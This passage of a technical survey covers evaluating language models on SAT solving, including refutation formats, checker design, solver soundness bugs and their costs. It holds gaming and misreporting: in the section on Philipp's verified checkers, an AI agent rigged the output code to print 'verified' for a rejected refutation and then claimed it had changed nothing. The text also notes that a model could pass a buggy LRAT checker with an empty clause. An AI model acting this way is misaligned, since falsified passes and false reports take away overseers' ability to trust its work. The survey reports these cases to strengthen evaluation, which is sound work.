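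Es-sebbani and colleagues found that one of the models they tested, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, often exceeded the output limit. On one family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, it gave a valid assignment 26.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the related model Phi-4-reasoning. These two figures don't show how much of the gap comes from worse reasoning and how much from truncated replies, so readers also need the truncation rates, which the paper reports separately.

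A researcher could instead leave out the unreadable replies, but this may overstate the model's accuracy. Models are more likely to reach their output limit on difficult formulas, so the readable replies will tend to come from easier ones. It is better to report the share of all replies that are correct and the number of errors in each category.

A model can label a formula correctly without giving a valid assignment. In the same study, on another family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right label for all 60 prompts but a valid assignment for only 5. Since every formula in that family is satisfiable, a model could get all the labels right by answering "satisfiable" every time.

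### Credit for satisfying most of the clauses

An assignment that breaks even one clause out of 320 gets no credit, because the share of clauses satisfied is a misleading score. A random assignment satisfies each three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so on average it satisfies 280 of the 320 and scores 87.5%, even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

Finding the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible is a different problem, called MaxSAT, which Zhao and colleagues test separately. To measure near misses on the ordinary search problem, a researcher can report the number of unsatisfied clauses alongside the pass rate and compare it with the 40 that a random guess would leave unsatisfied.

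A model can also satisfy most clauses but solve very few formulas. Utsho and colleagues give a rough calculation that assumes a model satisfies each clause independently with probability p, so it satisfies all m clauses with probability pᵐ. With 320 clauses, a model that satisfied 99% of them on average would solve only about 4% of the formulas. The calculation is rough because real clauses share variables and so are not independent.

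## Checking an answer of "unsatisfiable"

A model that answers "unsatisfiable" usually gives only that word. Comparing the answer with MiniSAT's label shows whether it is correct, but not whether the model ruled out every assignment or just guessed.

The researcher can ask the model to support an answer of "unsatisfiable" with evidence. A refutation proves that no assignment satisfies the formula, and a program can check it without searching. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together, and a minimal correction set is a set of clauses whose removal leaves the rest satisfiable. Cores and correction sets are much shorter than most refutations, but checking them requires a solver.

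### Reverse unit propagation

A refutation is a list of new clauses, each of which must pass a test against the formula and the clauses added before it. The last is the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy because it has no literals.

Resolution, the oldest test, derives (A ∨ B) from (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), where A and B stand for any other literals, because x can make only one of the two clauses true. Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation, but writing out each step is tedious. Solvers now mostly rely on reverse unit propagation (RUP). To test a new clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and runs unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, no satisfying assignment can make all those literals false, so the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

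The clause that MiniSAT learnt in the opening section's example, (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃), passes this test, because assuming that x₁ and x₃ are true leads directly to the conflict that produced it. Every clause learnt in this way passes, so a solver can produce a refutation by printing its learnt clauses in the order it learnt them. MiniSAT 2.2 doesn't have this feature, but newer solvers such as CaDiCaL do.

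Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a complete refutation that is short enough to follow by hand. The formula has four clauses:

1. (x ∨ y)
2. (x ∨ ¬y)
3. (¬x ∨ y)
4. (¬x ∨ ¬y)

A refutation can't go straight to the empty clause here. No clause has just one literal, so there is nothing to propagate. It takes two steps:

- Step 5 adds the clause (x). If x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 is then false.
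- Step 6 adds the empty clause. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 is then false.

If clause 4 were missing, setting both variables to true would satisfy the formula. Step 5 would still pass, but step 6 would fail, because propagation would set x and y to true without making any clause false. A rejected refutation, like a rejected assignment, shows only that this attempt failed.

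### DRAT and LRAT

The standard file format for refutations is DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". With x as variable 1 and y as variable 2, the refutation above takes two lines:

```
1 0
0
```

Deletion is one of the two features that DRAT adds to plain RUP. A line starting with "d" removes a clause that the refutation no longer needs, which saves the checker time and memory. Deletion can't make a satisfiable formula look unsatisfiable, since removing a clause never rules out an assignment.

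The other feature is the resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT) rule, which allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) defines the rule as a test on a literal ℓ in the new clause C. For every existing clause D that contains ¬ℓ, the literals of C are combined with those of D, leaving out ¬ℓ. Each combined clause must either contain both a variable and its negation or pass the RUP test.

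The rule is safe because adding C may rule out some solutions but never all of them. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula but makes every literal in C false. Each combined clause holds under that assignment, so each D must contain a true literal other than ¬ℓ. If we switch ℓ to true, every D therefore stays true, and C becomes true as well. Reaching the empty clause thus still proves that the original formula was unsatisfiable.

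A DRAT checker has to find out for itself which clauses propagate at each step, and a long refutation may contain millions of clauses to search through. LRAT, a later format, adds hints. Each line gives the new clause's number, its literals, and then the clauses that propagate, in order, ending with the one that becomes false:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

On the first line, 5 is the clause number, 1 is the literal x, and the hints are clauses 1 and 2. The checker reads only the clauses named in the hints, so its work on a RUP step is proportional to their length. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an earlier format, GRIT, and note that checking an LRAT file can now take less time than solving the formula. Because the checker doesn't search, it is also simple enough for researchers to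 prove its code correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, reports that one such checker verified 68,667 added clauses in under nine seconds.

DRAT is probably the better choice for a refutation that a language model writes itself. The search that LRAT avoids takes almost no time on a short refutation, and a wrong hint would make the checker reject an otherwise valid step. The widely used checker drat-trim can add the hints afterwards.

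### Checking a minimal core

An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the clauses that cannot all hold. It is minimal if removing any one of its clauses makes the rest satisfiable. Adding two clauses to the four above gives a formula with more than one minimal core:

5. (x ∨ z)
6. (¬y ∨ ¬z)

Clauses 1 to 4 form a minimal core. Clauses 5 and 6 together imply clause 2, (x ∨ ¬y), so they can replace it, and clauses 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 form another minimal core. The second core is larger but still minimal, because removing any of its five clauses leaves a satisfiable set. A researcher therefore shouldn't mark a model's core by comparing it with the one a program happens to find.

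To check a claimed core of s clauses, the researcher runs the solver s + 1 times:

1. Run it once on the whole core, which must be unsatisfiable.
2. Run it s more times, leaving out a different clause each time. Every one of these sets must be satisfiable.

Zhao and colleagues include finding minimal cores among their tasks, and they call a core minimal if every proper subset of it is satisfiable. A core of 64 clauses, the number in their largest evaluation formulas, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ proper subsets. A checker needs to test only the 64 subsets that leave out a single clause, because every other proper subset is contained in one of them, and any subset of a satisfiable set is satisfiable.

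The s satisfiable results come with assignments that a simple checker can confirm. Only the first run requires trusting the solver's report of unsatisfiability, and a refutation can confirm that result too. A researcher can also record separately whether the core is unsatisfiable and whether it is minimal, since an unsatisfiable core that is not minimal still contains a real conflict.

Without the minimality condition, a model could always answer correctly by listing every clause. Even with the condition, listing every clause is correct whenever the whole formula is a minimal core, as the original four clauses are. A test should therefore use formulas that would still be unsatisfiable without some of their clauses, or at least report how often listing every clause would be correct.

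A refutation also yields a core. If every step uses RUP, the researcher can find the core by following the hints from the empty clause back to the original clauses. In the six-clause formula, the refutation above leads back to clauses 1 to 4. A core found this way need not be minimal.

### Checking a minimal correction set

A correction set is a set of clauses whose removal makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. It is minimal if putting back any of the removed clauses makes the formula unsatisfiable again. In the six-clause formula, clause 1 is a minimal correction set. Removing only clause 2 isn't enough, because clauses 5 and 6 keep the formula unsatisfiable, but clauses 2 and 5 together form a minimal correction set. A correction set must include at least one clause from every core, because any core left intact would keep the formula unsatisfiable.

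The check mirrors the one for cores. To check a set of k removed clauses, the researcher first runs the solver on the remaining clauses, which must be satisfiable. The researcher then runs it k more times, putting back a different removed clause each time, and each of these formulas must be unsatisfiable. No other combinations need testing, because putting back more clauses can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. But k of the k + 1 results are "unsatisfiable", so this check relies more on the solver than the check for cores does.

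A model may also guess a correction set by luck. Removing clause 1, 3 or 4 alone makes the example satisfiable, so half of all single-clause guesses succeed. Guessing may also work on matched pairs, where the unsatisfiable formula often needs only one small edit to become satisfiable. Tests of correction sets therefore need a random-guessing baseline, whereas a model is very unlikely to guess a large core. Zhao and colleagues found that models generally did worst on these two tasks.

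### When a refutation is too long to write

A model can have a sound reason for answering "unsatisfiable" and still be unable to write a refutation. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The formula has one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, which is true if the pigeon is in the hole. One group of clauses puts every pigeon in some hole, and another forbids any two pigeons from sharing one. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses.

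Anyone who recognises the pigeonhole puzzle can see at once that the formula is unsatisfiable. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of these formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution has no rule for counting, so a refutation must cover an enormous number of arrangements.

If a formula's shortest resolution refutation is exponentially long, so is its shortest RUP refutation. RUP is a more succinct format, as *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes, but each RUP step expands into at most one resolution step per variable.

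Random 3-SAT formulas have the same difficulty. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables high enough to make nearly all large formulas unsatisfiable, nearly all of them need exponentially long resolution refutations. This result describes how refutation length grows with formula size, and small formulas are manageable. With 10 variables, a RUP refutation never needs more than 1,023 lines, because it can follow a tree that splits on one variable at a time and add one clause for each branching point. With 75 variables, a solver still finishes quickly, but its refutation may run to hundreds of clauses, which is a lot for a model to write without a mistake.

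Stronger proof systems can make some of these refutations much shorter. As Bryant and colleagues explain, the RAT rule lets a refutation introduce new variables, which gives DRAT the power of a system called extended resolution. To define a new variable z as "a and b", it adds three clauses:

(z ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (¬z ∨ a), (¬z ∨ b)

The first clause passes the RAT test on z because no existing clause contains ¬z. The other two pass on ¬z because only the first clause contains z, and resolving it with either of them gives a clause that contains both a variable and its negation.

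Stephen Cook showed in 1976 how such definitions shorten the pigeonhole refutation. The new variables describe an arrangement with one pigeon and one hole fewer. The last pigeon leaves, and any other pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole the last pigeon left. If no pigeons shared a hole in the original arrangement, none share one in the new arrangement. Repeating this step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which contradicts the assumption that no pigeons share. The number of steps in the refutation grows only as a fixed power of n.

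Another approach is to use a proof system that supports counting arguments. A clause such as (p ∨ q ∨ r) becomes the inequality p + q + r ≥ 1, with true as 1 and false as 0. Adding the inequalities for all n + 1 pigeons shows that at least n + 1 variables are true. But the rule against sharing allows at most one true variable per hole, so at most n can be true, which contradicts the first bound. The proof format VeriPB supports such proofs.

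In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. Many of these solvers recover the original puzzle from the clauses and solve that instead. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by counting how many rooks fit in the rows. The solvers write their proofs in DRAT, its generalisation DPR, or VeriPB, and formally verified checkers confirm them. The paper also describes another family that is hard for clause-learning solvers, made of constraints on whether an odd or even number of variables is true. Clause-learning solvers can need exponentially long refutations for such constraints, while the elimination method used for linear equations takes polynomial time.

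Repetition also makes refutations long. Bryant and colleagues point out that a refutation can run to hundreds of millions of steps and often repeats the same pattern with different variables. In their format, DRATL, a proof writer can state a pattern once as a lemma and apply it many times, and a program then expands the proof into ordinary DRAT. This is closer to how people write proofs and might suit language models too, though Bryant and colleagues didn't test that.

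A model's failure to produce a refutation is weak evidence that it guessed. For a pigeonhole formula, one sentence about counting is a better reason to answer "unsatisfiable" than thousands of lines of resolution, but a DRAT checker can't verify it. Researchers who require refutations should use formulas known to have short ones, or accept a format that suits the argument.

### Refutations from language models

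Neural networks produced refutations before researchers asked chatbots for them. *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (2024) presents NeuRes, a specialised network that searches for a satisfying assignment and a resolution refutation in parallel. When NeuRes found a shorter refutation than the one in its training data, the training procedure replaced the old one with it.

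The most direct test for language models is Merlin-Bench, from *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tasks, the model must write DRAT refutations about small hardware circuits, such as a queue or a controller that shares access between several users. For each circuit, a program writes a formula that is satisfiable if and only if the circuit can reach a forbidden state within a set number of steps. All eight circuits are safe, so every formula is unsatisfiable. The model has 600 seconds and one attempt to submit a file of at most 16 MiB, which drat-trim checks.

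Shu and colleagues scored two models separately on DRAT in a follow-up experiment with 16 problems and three runs. With a study guide written without any examples of earlier work, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid refutation for 12.0 problems on average, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra for 4.3. Terra's average rose to 8.7 with a guide that Sol had written from its own attempts at other proof tasks, and to 7.0 with a guide from Terra's own attempts. Sol gained only 0.7 from its own guide. These differences are rough because there were only 16 problems, but the gap between the two models is large.

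The models worked on the task as agents that could write and run code, so an agent could pass by writing a solver that prints its learnt clauses. Writing such a solver is a useful skill, but it doesn't require the model to reason through the refutation in words. The task also doesn't test whether a model can tell that a formula is unsatisfiable, because the instructions call for a refutation from the start.

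Tools made a large difference elsewhere in the benchmark. When Shu and colleagues removed them for 18 problems on network flow, set cover and MaxSAT, Sol's score fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2, and neither solved any of the six MaxSAT problems. Shu and colleagues didn't repeat this test for DRAT, but scores without tools would probably be very low there too, because the circuit formulas are so large.

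They also asked for certificates on 2-SAT, where a short certificate always exists. Each clause (a ∨ b) gives two implications: if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. A certificate of unsatisfiability is a chain of implications from some variable to its negation and another chain back. In Philipp's four-clause formula, x implies y, which implies ¬x, and ¬x implies y, which implies x. With tools, all three GPT-5.6 models solved all six 2-SAT problems, though the certificate could be an assignment if the formula was satisfiable.

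There appears to be no published test of language models writing DRAT or LRAT refutations without tools. The closest evidence is in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026). They asked models to write proofs in a small language for natural deduction. This style of logic is closer to an ordinary written argument, and each line follows from earlier ones by a named rule. They left out satisfiability problems because a model could hand them to a solver.

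One of their tasks is still a proof of unsatisfiability in another form. It describes a circuit whose output is wrong and asks for a proof that at least one gate must be faulty. This is the same as showing that the description contradicts the claim that all the gates work. There are 200 problems, typically with about 10 premises and 18 variables. Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored each proof twice, with a strict checker and with a lenient one that overlooks minor slips and stops at the first serious error:

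| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 14% |

The first three models usually had a workable proof but made small mistakes that made it invalid. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of minor slips per line, at 3.9%, but its proofs rarely passed even the lenient checker. Some older models left out the hard part. Half of DeepSeek-V3's proofs contained words such as "skip" or "omit", and in one it wrote that it had left out the detailed steps because of the proof's "complexity and length".

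All 200 problems follow one template, so a model that works out the method once can reuse it. Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but the difference between the two checkers still matters for anyone who plans to ask for refutations. The RUP checker fills in the propagation steps itself, but it rejects the whole refutation if a single necessary clause contains a literal with the wrong sign. A researcher who records the first line that fails, as well as the verdict, can tell a copying slip near the end from an argument that never worked.

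## How far the solver can be trusted, and what checking costs

A researcher can confirm a solver's "satisfiable" answer by checking the assignment it prints, but must trust an "unsatisfiable" answer unless the solver also outputs a proof of it.

In a matched pair, only the unsatisfiable label depends on trusting the solver, and the satisfying assignment for the other formula can be used to test that label. This assignment satisfies every clause the two formulas share, so if the label is correct, the assignment must violate the original version of the edited clause. If it satisfies that clause too, the solver has made a mistake. The test takes at most three lookups, but it is weak because it tries only one assignment.

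Zhang and colleagues used 70 pairs at each size, so one wrong label changes the share of pairs that a model gets right by at most 1/70, or 1.4 percentage points. A bug would have to cause wrong labels fairly often to change the conclusions, and it would then probably be noticeable, because the share of satisfiable formulas at each clause ratio would no longer follow the expected curve.

### Earlier searches for solver bugs

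Much of the evidence on wrong labels comes from SMT solvers, which contain a SAT solver but also handle integers, arrays and other kinds of data. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues tested seven mature SMT solvers on automatically altered formulas and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs.

*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a similar method, which swaps operators in a formula to find cases where two solvers disagree. It also counts the soundness bugs (those that produce wrong results) that users had already reported: fewer than 150 in the solver Z3 over more than three years, and fewer than 50 in CVC4 over more than eight. Nearly all of them were discovered through applications that relied on the solvers, not through automated tests.

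These counts probably overstate the risk for MiniSAT, which has far less code and does a simpler job. Karthikeyan and colleagues put the size of leading SAT solvers at hundreds of thousands of lines, whereas MiniSAT began with about 600.

SAT solver developers responded to the risk of bugs by asking for proofs. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, entrants in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas have had to supply proofs of unsatisfiability since 2013. The organisers later extended the rule to all main-track entrants.

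### The bugs that Philipp reported in November 2026

Philipp used AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, to build and formally verify proof checkers. The agents then compared these checkers and other reference tools with existing software, and found soundness bugs in three proof checkers and five solvers.

Each of the three proof checkers accepted a "refutation" of a satisfiable formula:

- **lrat-check**, which comes with drat-trim, accepts an empty clause whose hints don't lead to a conflict, or that has no hints at all. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) holds whenever x₂ is true, but lrat-check verifies the one-line refutation `3 0 0`.
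- **lrat-trim 0.2.0** mishandles clauses that contain both a variable and its negation. It accepts a refutation of (x₁ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₁), which holds when x₁ is false.
- **drat-trim** reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, so −010 becomes −8. If a file contains the clauses `8 0` and `-010 0`, drat-trim finds a contradiction between x₈ and ¬x₈, although the second clause should mean ¬x₁₀.

The bugs in lrat-trim and drat-trim shouldn't affect ordinary random 3-SAT files, because the generator picks three different variables for each clause and wouldn't normally write leading zeros. The lrat-check bug is more serious for anyone who asks a language model for LRAT refutations, because a model could pass the check by submitting an empty clause without any reasoning to support it. Someone had already reported this bug and proposed a fix before Philipp's agents found 229 cases of it.

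The solver bugs have more specialised triggers:

| Solver | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z3 | A condition on the size of a set's union with itself | "Unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable problem; a related set problem gives the opposite error |
| Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 | Definitions made side by side, where one uses a name that another redefines | Wrong labels in both directions |
| clasp 3.4 | A rule that offers a choice of two or more facts and also has one of them in its own weighted condition | "Unsatisfiable" for a program with two solutions |
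| Sundance | A condition that the input file withdraws before asking the question | "Unsatisfiable", with a valid refutation of a different problem |

In the z3 example, B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0, and B ∪ B has four members. Setting B to the whole set satisfies these conditions, but z3 returns "unsatisfiable" with its default settings. It also mislabels some problems that involve integer division, but only under two options that are off by default.

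Clasp solves sets of logical rules called answer-set programs. Its bug, which comes from a step that simplifies rules, can also make it report a wrong optimum. The usual tool for preparing clasp's input avoids the faulty pattern, so the bug affects files that people write by hand or generate with other software.

The Sundance bug shows that a proof checker can't detect when a solver has worked on the wrong formula. One test file states that x = 1, withdraws that statement, then states that x = 2 and tests whether the remaining conditions can hold. Sundance ignores the withdrawal and refutes "x = 1 and x = 2". Philipp's verified checker accepts the refutation because it is correct for the formula that Sundance produced. A test of language models could go wrong in the same way if a script put one version of a formula in the prompt and gave the solver another, so the script should generate the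 prompt and the solver's input from the same file.

Philipp reported most of the bugs to the developers on 18 November. Within three days, the clasp developers had fixed both bugs in clasp, and the z3 developers had closed all three of their reports, two with a fix. The drat-trim report had no reply yet. The current version of Bitwuzla already had a fix.

### How the agents verified their checkers

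The agents first used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a proof, to define a valid LRAT refutation and prove that any formula with one is unsatisfiable. They generated a reference checker from these definitions, then wrote a faster one in the programming language Rust and verified it with a tool called Verus. The resulting theorem also covers how the program reads the formula, so if the checker accepts, the input file must describe a formula with no satisfying assignment.

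A human reviewed the definitions, but nobody read the code or the proofs. For LRAT, the definitions in Isabelle take only 26 lines. Verus relies on z3, so the agents extended z3 to write certificates and checked those too. They confirmed all 3,726 z3 answers that Verus used for three checkers and 17 example programs.

The two LRAT checkers agreed on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 that they had to reject. They also rejected five false refutations that the agents built as attacks.

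One attack succeeded by changing the code that prints the result. The altered program printed "verified" for a refutation it had rejected when a certain environment variable was set. The program still passed formal verification because the proof didn't cover the text printed at the end. The agent that made the change reported that it had created nothing. Philipp then froze the printing code, so any change to it raises an alarm.

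The proofs make a false acceptance unlikely, but they depend on correct definitions, proof tools and compilers. Models from one family also wrote and reviewed almost everything, so they may miss the same errors.

Philipp's fast checker is quick enough for everyday use. On 65 refutations of between 10 MB and 4.6 GB, it matched the speed of lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison, when both used one processor thread. With eight threads, it needed 38% of lrat-trim's time. It was about 12 times as fast as lrat-check and, on the 29 refutations of up to 150 MB, about 8 times as fast as cake_lpr, an older verified checker. These ratios are approximate because the tests ran on one laptop that was also doing other work. The correctness proof for cake_lpr covers its machine code, whereas Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler.

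### Known problems with MiniSAT 2.2

None of the bugs that Philipp describes affects MiniSAT 2.2 on small random formulas. They are in other programs, and the ones in solvers occur only with features that a DIMACS file can't express.

Wolf (2014), in *Minisat::Solver says UNSAT but Minisat::SimpSolver says SAT (incremental solving)*, reported a wrong "satisfiable" answer from the version of MiniSAT that simplifies formulas before solving them. It happened in incremental use, where a program adds clauses and runs the solver again without starting afresh. Simplification may have removed variables that later clauses needed. Users can prevent this by marking those variables in advance.

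This problem could arise when someone tests a model's values one at a time in the same MiniSAT session, but not when they restart the solver for each formula. The plain version of the solver avoids the simplification, and checking the printed assignment would expose a wrong "satisfiable" either way.

There appears to be no public report of MiniSAT 2.2 giving a wrong label in a single run on a small random formula. Wrong labels are more likely to come from a mistake in the researcher's script. For example, MiniSAT exits with code 10 for "satisfiable", 20 for "unsatisfiable" and a different code if it reaches no decision. A script that treats every code except 10 as "unsatisfiable" will give that label to every formula on which the solver ran out of time, including satisfiable ones.

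### Getting more assurance

The simplest improvement is to run a second solver and investigate any disagreement. The second solver should have a separate code base, as CaDiCaL does. Glucose, another solver, is based on MiniSAT and may share its bugs.

Agreement between two programs doesn't prove that their result is correct, though. Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, point to two mathematical searches that missed objects despite independent verification. Results can also disagree because of a reporting error. In one part of their work, they found exactly half as many solutions as an earlier study had reported, because the earlier figure was a misprint.

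For small formulas, brute force is a better check than a second solver because the program is so simple. It can usually reject an assignment after checking about eight clauses, so trying every assignment of 25 variables takes about 270 million clause checks. At a billion checks per second, this would take 0.3 seconds. It would take 9 seconds for 30 variables and more than three months for 50.

Brute force could therefore confirm every label in the test sets of Hazra and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, and the labels for problems with up to 25 variables in Zhang and colleagues' study.

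Larger formulas need a solver that writes refutations. The standard release of MiniSAT 2.2 doesn't, but modified versions do:

- The download page for MiniSat lists a proof-logging edition of the older version 1.14, which runs 10–20% slower. The developers introduce it with the joke that "there is a risk that it works".
- Heule (2013) wrote a patch that lets MiniSAT 2.2 write refutations in DRUP, a forerunner of DRAT without the RAT rule. The download page *DRUP checker* has the patch, along with a basic checker of just over 100 lines.
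- The programmer digama0, in *Adding FRAT style proofs to Minisat*, built on the DRUP version to add a format called FRAT, which other tools can process further.

Altmanninger (2019), in *[Patch] Do not delete reason clauses*, found that MiniSAT's refutations sometimes delete a clause that still accounts for a variable's current value. Most DRAT checkers ignore such deletions, but a checker that carries them out may reject the refutation. The label may still be correct, but the researcher then has no proof of it.

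Using a current solver is probably easier. CaDiCaL writes LRAT proofs directly, and Kissat writes DRAT proofs, which drat-trim can convert to LRAT. A verified checker should then test the LRAT proof against the original formula. That way, a bug in the solver or in drat-trim can make the check fail, but it can't make the checker accept a refutation of a satisfiable formula.

The last option is to turn the refutation into a theorem in Lean, another proof assistant. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool for this, lrat-catcher. It runs a verified checker inside Lean and produces a named theorem that the formula is unsatisfiable. Szeider tested the tool by damaging its input in 13 ways, such as swapping two parts of a refutation or cutting one short. Every damaged import failed without producing a theorem.

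Lrat-catcher runs the checker as compiled code, so using it still requires trusting Lean's compiler, which nobody has verified. Lean's main advantage is that a researcher can also use it to prove that the formula correctly represents the original problem. This could help when a program has to translate a puzzle from words into a formula. A random formula has no original problem, so an ordinary verified checker is enough.

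### What solving and checking cost

For random 3-SAT near the threshold, MiniSAT should need well under a millisecond of search for 10 variables and a few milliseconds for 75, so starting the program may take longer than solving the formula. Search time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Unsatisfiable formulas with 200 to 250 variables probably take seconds, and those with 300 to 400 can take from minutes to many hours. These are rough estimates for an ordinary laptop, and times vary widely between formulas.

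Refutations of the smaller problems are short. For example, a refutation over 75 variables with 500 learnt clauses of ten literals each takes up about 18 kB of text, and any checker can process it almost instantly.

The table shows how the costs grow on structured problems. Bright and colleagues used CaDiCaL to find pairs of 10 × 10 Latin squares with certain properties. A Latin square is a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. After each solution, they added a clause to exclude it, until the solver proved that none remained. The first three rows give average solver times over 45 runs, along with the size and checking time of a DRAT refutation. The last row, from Szeider, is for a problem about colouring graphs, with an LRAT refutation that cake_lpr checked.

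| Problem | Solver time | Size of refutation | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin squares, easiest case | 0.9 seconds | 2.1 MiB | Under 1 second |
| Latin squares, second-hardest case | 33 minutes | 1.6 GiB | 54 minutes |
| Latin squares, hardest case | 100 minutes | 3.6 GiB | 3.2 hours |
| Graph colouring | 4.9 hours | 58.7 GB | 43 minutes |

Checking took longer than solving in the two harder Latin-square cases, but only about a seventh as long in the graph-colouring problem. The hints in LRAT probably account for much of this difference, although the problems, machines and checkers also differ.

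The number of variables in a formula doesn't reliably predict the size of its refutation. Szeider's pigeonhole formula, with 10 pigeons and 9 holes, has only 90 variables, but its refutation takes up 63 MB. The fastest verified checker in that comparison, lrat_isa, processed it in 0.14 seconds of processor time, while lrat-catcher took 3.2 seconds and an older Lean tool ran out of memory. On a 276 MB refutation, lrat-catcher needed about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa.

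The largest refutations are far too big for most researchers to store. Szeider cites one of almost 200 TB for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Szeider also checked 174 TB of refutations for the empty hexagon problem in geometry without saving them to disk. All 312,418 parts of the problem passed, but Szeider does not claim the final theorem because an early version of the tool recorded the results in a way that made them logically inconsistent with one another. Fixing this would mean solving the whole problem again.

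A later import did produce a complete theorem from 25.9 TB of refutations. The theorem is that 312 is the smallest n for which every red-and-blue colouring of the numbers 1 to n contains 3 evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. Solving took 4,045 hours of processor time, and checking in Lean took another 1,087.

### Querying the model costs more

Tests of language models use much smaller formulas, and running the model costs far more than running the solver. Zhang and colleagues used more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. At 10 milliseconds each, MiniSAT could label them all in about half a minute, and checking refutations would add little time.

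If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per formula, at 100 tokens per second and $10 per million tokens, each answer takes 200 seconds and costs 20 cents. All 2,700 formulas would cost $540 and take more than six days one after another, although a researcher can send many queries at once. Real prices and answer lengths vary widely, but even a model 100 times faster would take longer than the solver.

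The solver can account for more of the computing time when a researcher wants rare formulas, such as unsatisfiable ones at low clause-to-variable ratios. If only one formula in 100,000 were unsatisfiable, collecting 70 of them at 10 milliseconds per run would take about 19 hours. That is still manageable, since an ordinary computer can do it and the researcher can reuse the formulas for every model.

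Zhang and colleagues say that prompt length, timeouts and the budget for model queries limited their testing of larger formulas. To save money, they skipped the smallest formulas for o1 and stopped testing some models early. They tested o1 and DeepSeek-reasoner on formulas with 75 variables but not 60, and did the reverse for most other models. GPT-5 timed out on most formulas with 50 variables. These gaps make the models harder to compare. Unlike more model queries, verified refutations for the "unsatisfiable" labels would have added almost nothing to the cost.

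## When the problem is stated in words

In most of the tests so far, the model and the solver receive the same clauses. When the model receives a story instead, the solver still needs a formula, and its verdict applies to the story only if the formula matches it. As with the Sundance bug, a refutation may be valid but prove the wrong formula unsatisfiable.

### Turning a formula into a puzzle

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, made 2,100 logic puzzles from randomly generated formulas. One of their examples, with shorter variable names, is

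(c) ∧ (¬b ∨ a) ∧ (¬a) ∧ (¬c ∨ b)

The language model GPT-4o invented a setting in which three musicians choose whether to perform jazz, rock, both or neither. It used a to mean "Alice performs in jazz", b to mean "Bob performs in jazz" and c to mean "Carol performs in rock". It turned each clause into a condition, and the last one became "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". The puzzle is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. They can't. Carol performs in rock, so Bob must perform in jazz. Alice must then perform in jazz too, but the third condition forbids that.

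Each puzzle then had to pass two automatic checks. GPT-4o compared the conditions with the clauses to check for anything missing or added. A language model also translated the conditions back into a formula, and a solver labelled the result. Wei and colleagues discarded the puzzle if the comparison failed or the new label differed from the original.

Readers of a story might also assume rules that the formula doesn't contain, such as that each musician picks only one genre. The prompt therefore states that the background adds no constraints and that all choices are independent unless a condition links them.

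Finally, Wei and colleagues checked 100 puzzles by hand. The background and the meanings of the variables were right in all of them, and the translation of clauses into conditions was right in 97%. They describe one error, in which p means that Dr. Brown has project 0 and q means that Dr. Brown has project 1. The clause (¬p ∨ q) should have become "if Dr. Brown has project 0, then Dr. Brown also has project 1", but GPT-4o wrote that Dr. Brown has project 1 if *not* assigned project 0, which is the clause (p ∨ q). Neither automatic check detected this error.

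The 97% is probably the share of puzzles without errors, rather than the share of correct clauses. The average puzzle has about 20 clauses, so if 3% of clauses were wrong, almost half the puzzles would contain an error. The estimate of 3 faulty puzzles in 100 is also rough, and the full set could plausibly contain anywhere from about a dozen to 180 faulty puzzles.

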